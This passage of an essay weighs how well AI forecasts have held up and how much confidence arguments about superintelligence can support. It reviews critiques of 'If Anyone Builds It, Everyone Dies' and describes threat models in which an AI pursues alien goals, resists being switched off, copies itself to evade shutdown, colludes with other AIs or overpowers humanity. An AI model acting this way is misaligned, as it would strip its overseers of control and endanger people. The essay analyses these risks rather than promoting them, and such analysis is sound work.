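An update in July 2026 raised the pace to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. The method of averaging matters about as much as the new data. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The August update also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one, and a survey measure of public worry about AI had barely changed.

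Then AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which had lagged behind the scenario, appeared to overtake it. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used estimates from the research group METR to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. This would put AI's acceleration of its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, and even some of the boldest forecasters were confident that progress would be slower than it was. But METR's figures are rough. It thought that total progress at Anthropic, from all causes, might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

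The authors graded their own work and chose the measures. Even so, a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction has been more accurate than most cautious forecasts. So far this is true only of its early part, and the events that made it famous were predicted for 2027.

### Forecasts made to be checked

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its monthly newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

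| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
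| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's median forecasts for mathematics and AI research were almost exactly right, one for software was too high, and two others were too low. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives these medians an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to each question.

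Checks like this require specific forecasts. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published a questionnaire of about thirty questions, because he kept meeting people with very confident opinions about AI that nothing could refute. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) wrote that these people would say that AI can never reason, but would not say that AI will never beat a human at the board game Go. Half of his questions asked for a probability, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email readers once a year until 2030 to show them how their answers had held up.

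The planners who forecast nuclear capacity for 2000 gave ranges that were far too narrow, but a range can also be too wide to be useful. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". That range very probably contains the answer, but it doesn't help someone decide what to do in the next twenty years.

### Jobs, growth and other effects

Bold forecasts have been much less accurate about AI's effect on work. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, said people should "stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. If he was 99% sure it would happen within five years, his Brier score is 0.98.

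Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Programs can read some kinds of scan as well as specialists do, but radiologists also examine unusual cases, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton's advice depended on whether programs could do all of these tasks, what hospitals and regulators would allow, and whether cheaper scans would lead doctors to order more of them. He gave a reason only for his claim about reading images.

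*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, counts Hinton's as a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked only the one about Olympiad gold as a hit. The other misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman's miss is milder than it looks because he wrote only that "we may see" this happen.

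The ledger's score of one correct forecast in five seems to contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. They differ partly because the ledger counts a forecast as wrong if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, while Todd considers how late the event was. The ledger also consists of the most prominent predictions, and five are too few to support a percentage.

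Some forecasters who made bold predictions about AI's abilities did not expect it to transform the economy quickly. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that AI would not have raised economic growth by 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and in October 2026 he still saw no large effect on output or employment. Forecasters who combined bold predictions about abilities with cautious ones about the economy have the best record so far. People who expected little from AI were also right about growth, but often for the wrong reason, since they had underestimated the technology.

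Revenue is the main exception to the pattern. In Epoch AI's survey, even the enthusiasts expected only about half the true figure for 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A company can start paying for AI within weeks, but changing how its staff work takes far longer, so its spending can rise sharply before national statistics show any effect. The internet's spread was likewise easier to forecast than its effects on society.

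Forecasters could predict what AI would be able to do by extending long series of test scores and computing costs, but they had no comparable trend for jobs and growth because AI had not yet changed either by much. The lack of a large effect by late 2026 is evidence against forecasts of one by then, but we can learn little from it about forecasts that the effect will come only after AI can do all the tasks in a job. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and the deadline for that forecast has not yet passed.

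## How much confidence arguments about superintelligence can support

Nobody can yet check a forecast of what a superintelligence would do, so we can judge how confident forecasters should be only by examining their reasons. The most confident forecast comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

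This forecast gives no date and excludes any superintelligence built by a quite different method. Within those limits, the authors are close to certain. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That is bolder than the book's claim, because it is also a prediction that someone will build such an AI in Roose's lifetime. A person who thought there was an 80% chance of that could hardly put Roose's chance of being killed by AI above 80%, however sure they were of what a superintelligence would do.

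The book argues that engineers grow a modern AI rather than design it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers how it will behave in new situations. The book also argues that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks trains it to pursue goals, and that those goals will differ from the ones its makers intended, much as evolution favoured people who had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to achieve most goals, and a superintelligence that came into conflict with humanity would win.

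### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, that we can predict some things about what a mind far cleverer than ours would do, though some people object that nobody can. Someone playing chess against the program Stockfish can easily predict that it will win, even though foreseeing its moves would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever goal it is pursuing.

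A person can be unsure of every step and still be sure of the result, but in chess this confidence rests on a great deal of knowledge. Programmers built Stockfish to win, and its many recorded games show how strong it is. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points, so a club player rated 2,000 points below Stockfish can expect about one point in 100,000 games. Both sides also start with the same pieces, and the rules never change. If Stockfish started with only a king and three pawns, the club player would win.

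Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, but the claim that it would win a conflict with humans has some support. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in under a day and could probably beat all the world's grandmasters working together. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer compares people trying to contain a superintelligence with five-year-olds plotting to deceive their parents, who can't guess which clues will give them away. These comparisons make it likely that a large enough advantage in planning would defeat us. They don't show how large the advantage would have to be, or what resources an AI would start with in a world where people control the factories and power stations.

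The chess example also doesn't show what outcome a superintelligence would aim for. For that, the authors need a different kind of prediction. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, praises a passage in which they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". Predicting that a particular lottery ticket will lose is an easy call, even though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn. Similarly, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up. If nearly every possible goal would lead an AI to destroy us, we could predict the disaster without knowing the goal.

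Counting possibilities in this way works only if we know how likely each one is. We know this for a lottery, because it draws its numbers at random, and for heat, because physicists understand how it spreads. Nobody knows how likely AI training is to produce each possible goal, and training doesn't choose among them at random. Nearly every random arrangement of aircraft parts would fail to fly, yet airliners fly because engineers choose the arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can't choose an AI's goals the way engineers arrange parts, because they can select only for behaviour. This is a good reason to expect some mismatch between what developers want and what they get.

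McCluskey (2025) quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill's complaint that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* confuses two meanings of "misaligned". The word can describe an AI that sometimes fails to do what its developers intended, or one that tries hard to disempower all of humanity. We have plenty of evidence of the first kind of failure, but that evidence is a weaker reason to expect the second, which needs a further argument.

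### Whether humanity gets only one try

Clara Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but in *More Was Possible* she thinks the certainty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a premise that is barely defended. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". This would be true if AI jumped very quickly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves more steadily, developers can learn from each system's failures before building the next. Collier found only two sentences about such a jump in the book's introduction, and no real argument for it.

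Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a fast jump. Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could kill everyone, and nobody will have tested their safety methods on a system with that power. He and Soares compare trusting methods tested only on weaker systems to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. The problem is real, but its seriousness depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one. If the two are very similar, success with the safe one is good evidence about the dangerous one. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp difference.

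McCluskey thinks the speed of progress also affects who would win. An AI that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level could almost certainly conquer humanity. If AI instead took a decade to go from human level to being clearly, but not dramatically, better than any person at every task, he thinks it would be unlikely to conquer humanity. He also expects people to have built defences by then with the help of other advanced AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on our side, and that the AIs might cooperate against us. Kraus replies that alignment, making an AI's goals match what people intend, might not have to be perfect to prevent such cooperation.

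The reviewers also doubt that the book's arguments rule out using AI to solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI clever enough to find a solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Kraus finds it hard to exclude an AI capable enough to help and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone. McCluskey thinks there is perhaps a 75% chance that researchers already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. The book likens today's researchers to alchemists, but he thinks they are more like people training an army not to stage a coup. Tests give fairly good evidence that the soldiers will obey, but the hard part is knowing whether they will still obey in situations nobody has tested.

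The book argues that we should expect AI to have alien goals partly because engineers grow it instead of designing its values by hand. Collier's other objection is that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. A conclusion can be right for two different reasons, so this doesn't refute him. But if he would have expected disaster however AI was built, the fact that engineers grow it can't have added much to his confidence.

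Kraus also objects to the book's fictional example, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. When the story starts, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI rules. Kraus thinks people would react to the warning signs long before an AI became that capable. His objection weakens the book's argument only slightly, because the book presents Sable as an illustration, not a forecast.

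These reviewers accept that superintelligence poses a serious risk, but they dispute the argument that disaster is nearly certain. McCluskey calls the risk unacceptably high if people build superintelligence without further help from AI. The reviewer in The Argument calls the companies' plans "ludicrously dangerous".

### The record of people who predicted doom

Earlier predictions of catastrophe are a reason not to be too confident. Snow said nuclear explosions were certain within ten years unless governments reached an arms agreement, and he was wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The essay quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years must pass without the world ending before such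 a forecaster accepts that his reason for expecting the end was wrong.

Brand's question suits Ehrlich better than the 2025 book, because Ehrlich gave dates. Years without a superintelligence don't test the book's forecast. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. A superintelligence that left people alive would in fact prove the book wrong, but hardly any earlier event would, so readers have little chance to check the judgement behind it before it matters.

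Yudkowsky's own record offers a partial check. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, collected several of his predictions:

- In 1999, aged about twenty, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it, and that it could destroy the planet.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
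- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team with little computing power writing an AI that could reprogram itself and then improve explosively.

If "my own guess" meant a probability of 60% to 75%, the nanotechnology date has a Brier score of 0.36 to 0.56, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. His prediction of misuse remains untested because the technology never arrived. The book avoids this kind of error by giving no dates. The 2008 prediction is more relevant to the present argument because the sudden improvement it described was then a central premise of the case for doom. AI has so far needed vast amounts of computing power and data.

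Garfinkel says he picked these examples because they were bad, and that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would look better. One commenter replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records often never made a big claim. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and still giving his general view a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being unusually original doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable, which seems right. Yudkowsky's early warnings are a good reason to study his arguments, but they do little to support a figure such as 99.5%.

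### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject low and high figures alike. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways:

1. By counting similar cases, as car insurers do. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.
2. By reasoning from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often smaller ones hit the Earth and how frequency changes with size. Nobody has such a model of technological progress and politics.
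3. By pointing to a good record of personal judgement. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to something so different.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a very long record wouldn't show who exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

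They suspect that most errors overstate the risk. People who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates, because it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then happens. But that incentive fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They also said that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. A reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that claim about restrictions either, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

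Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle in a democracy, but it doesn't settle the matter, because companies that build a dangerous AI would also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. The two authors have a stronger case against treating a survey average as a measurement, but governments can use a rough probability without pretending to know it precisely.

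Their November 2026 position puts less emphasis on probabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will adapt slowly, which will delay its effects. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They want society to become more resilient and regard alignment as one of many defences.

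AI has so far changed jobs and economic growth slowly, which supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues that institutions delay AI's effects. This is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a slow hospital or ministry delays an AI that needs its cooperation but might not delay one that could act without it. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the assumption that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. They are right that this assumption needs an argument, but the assumption that superintelligence couldn't overcome them needs one too.

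### Confident claims that nothing will go wrong

The claim that superintelligence will never come is at least as hard to defend as the claim that it will kill everyone. Human brains exist, and no known law of physics makes them the limit of intelligence. Someone who says "never" would need to prove that superintelligence is impossible, as mathematicians did for squaring the circle, and nobody has.

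A more moderate view is that superintelligence is very far off. Hanson once asked researchers at an AI conference how far their fields had come in twenty years. They said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability, and he concluded that AI had at least a century to go. His arithmetic was sound, since even at 10% every twenty years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. McCluskey thinks Hanson may have been right about the kind of research those people were doing. But other researchers were making rapid progress with neural networks, which bypassed most of that research. Forecasters who relied on past rates of progress also underestimated AI in the 2020s.

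Other people accept that superintelligence may arrive but are sure it will be safe. They can point out that today's chatbots are mostly helpful. Collier notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025 and was very rarely hostile. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods that work on current systems may fail on much more capable ones. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would resemble the systems already tested, as people confident of safety assume, or be very different, as people confident of doom assume.

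Some sceptics expect companies to build a better ChatGPT that answers questions without having any long-term goals. The reviewer in The Argument thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book is about this point, and guesses that current projects will produce AIs that are superhuman only in some respects. But companies are also trying to build agents that carry out plans on their own, because customers will pay for them. The sceptics' expectation therefore depends on those companies failing or changing their minds.

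Pessimists Archive's essay calls both Ehrlich and Yudkowsky "utterly, utterly wrong". The dates Ehrlich gave for his predictions have passed, but Yudkowsky's main forecast hasn't yet been tested. The essay asks when Yudkowsky would admit his mistake. A reader could equally ask Pessimists Archive what evidence, short of a catastrophe, would show that the danger was real.

### Whose estimates to trust

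The people who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report how widely they disagreed:

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ended at | Median | Upper quarter began at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

These figures account for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by 2100, so they aren't directly comparable with the book's claim. If someone gives a 50% chance that one is built by 2100 and a 20% chance that it then causes extinction by that date, their figure for extinction by 2100 is 10%.

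The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Good short-term forecasters were as divided about the long-term risk as poor ones. If the good ones had agreed, we would have some reason to trust their estimates.

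Judgement may still be useful for long-term questions despite this result. The resolved questions covered many subjects, including carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so accuracy on them may not indicate much about accuracy on AI. On AI itself, the domain experts had been less wrong than the superforecasters and were also more worried. That is a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' figures if one must use any. It is a weak reason, because knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing whether people can control it.

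More evidence will be available in 2030. One of the forecasts is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

In 2023 the institute also tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement, by organising a structured exchange among 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but most of the gap remained. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found, whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

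The two groups disagreed mainly about how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and human institutions to cope, and the worried experts didn't. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the worried experts gave 40%, where severe harm included a large fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics' tiny figure for this century reflects confidence about both timing and safety, and the superforecasters have a poor record on the timing of AI progress.

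Two groups of well-informed people who have heard each other's best arguments still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. An outsider can't tell which group is right, so it would be a mistake to adopt either estimate with full confidence. A simple average of the two is about 10%.

### One more technology, or a more capable species

The sceptics and the worried experts disagreed partly about what to compare superintelligence with. Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and their choice of class can determine the forecast.

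In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Such technologies changed the world gradually, under human control, and none came close to wiping out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as "a separate species". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that this view appeals to people because they want it to be true.

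Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare superintelligence with the arrival of humans among other animals. Many large animals, and several other human species, died out as our own spread around the world. We wanted their land or their meat, usually without hating them, and they couldn't stop us.

Superintelligence doesn't fit well in the class of new technologies or the class of more intelligent species. Unlike electricity, it could make plans and resist being switched off. But people can train AI systems, test them for obedience and choose which ones to build on, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over the first humans. Even if the species comparison held, it wouldn't make extinction certain, since dogs and crows live well among people.

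Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence is more like past technologies or more like a more capable species can give some weight to both. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 1% in the first case and 60% in the second.

| Weight on "more capable species" | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 54% |

Even a small weight on the more alarming class gives a substantial risk of extinction. Putting that risk below 2% requires being more than 98% sure that superintelligence belongs with ordinary technologies, while putting it above 95% requires being almost sure that it belongs in the alarming class and that extinction is nearly certain within that class. McCluskey admits that he and MIRI can do little better than "reference class tennis" in explaining such a disagreement. If neither side can show that its comparison is the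 right one, neither can justify that much confidence.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to test a confident forecast is to list everything that has to happen for it to come true. Human extinction by AI might require six steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It has long-term goals of its own.
3. Those goals conflict with human survival.
4. Its makers fail to notice or correct this in time.
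5. It can overpower people and any AIs that defend them.
6. It kills everyone, instead of leaving some people alive.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. At 90% per step the result is 53%, and at 95% it is 74%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, someone must be more than 99% sure of each step on average. The book assumes the first step, but that confidence still requires about 99% for each of the other five.

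Bates used a chain of this kind in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and arrived at a risk of about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the estimates for each step range over several orders of magnitude, but the average is usually what matters for a decision. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the figure to act on is about 10%, although the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is only 1.4%.

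People who use long chains of argument often forget that the steps may be correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of the six steps has a 98% chance of holding, and a 50% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now 47%, because they all depend on how hard AI is to control. Someone who multiplies the six 80% estimates as if the steps were independent will get 26%, which is too low.

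There may also be several ways to complete a step. An AI might gain power in any of five ways: hacking computers, persuading people, earning money, making weapons or controlling robots. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 83%. In 1939 a sceptic could have listed six obstacles to an atomic bomb, given each a 60% chance of being overcome, and concluded that the bomb had a 5% chance of being built. The United States succeeded partly because it simultaneously tried several ways of making the explosive material.

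The same arithmetic can make catastrophe look likely. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and co-authors, sorts the ways humanity might survive into four. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or governments could ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals could turn out harmless, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these four has a 50% chance of saving us, given that the others have failed, the risk of destruction is 6%. If each has a 20% chance, the risk is 41%.

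Estimates of the probability of disaster tend to be low when they come from a list of steps that disaster requires, and high when they come from a list of ways to survive that each look doubtful. Adding items to either list strengthens its effect, so it is worth making both. Someone who gets 5% from one list and 40% from the other knows that their individual guesses are inconsistent, and has little basis for a figure near 0% or 100%.

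### Acting without knowing the odds

Someone who has no idea what superintelligence would do can't rule out a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a risk of that size can justify strong measures. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 830 million lives, and halving that chance would save about 415 million in expectation. This calculation uses a 10% probability and counts only people alive today, so it differs from the arguments like Pascal's wager that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against, in which an enormous stake makes even a tiny probability outweigh everything else.

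Yudkowsky compares the situation to a plane with an even chance of crashing, which its operators should ground before they investigate. Most people would also ground it at 10%, or even 1%. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how to restrict AI, because a grounded plane won't crash, whereas a restriction on AI might fail or backfire. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of cutting the risk from 10% to 5%, and a 40% chance of raising it to 15% by driving research into secret laboratories. On average, the risk would fall only to 9%. That would still save 83 million lives in expectation, but if the chance of backfiring were above 50%, the treaty would do more harm than good. A government therefore needs to know both how large the risk is and how a policy would change it.

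An agnostic also has reason to prefer measures that governments can reverse, because nobody could reverse a superintelligence's escape from human control. The biologists who met at Asilomar accepted strict rules that the authorities later relaxed as evidence came in. Governments could likewise lift a pause on AI, though the pause would delay benefits such as new medicines.

The difference between 10% and near-certainty still matters for choosing among measures. A commenter on Garfinkel's post gave the example of preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, that work makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with one in two if the risk from AI is 50%. A person who is sure that all current safety research will fail has no reason to fund it, and may support almost any restriction that could stop superintelligence.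 Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support a treaty to slow or halt the most dangerous projects, but should also fund safety research, better monitoring and protection against other disasters.
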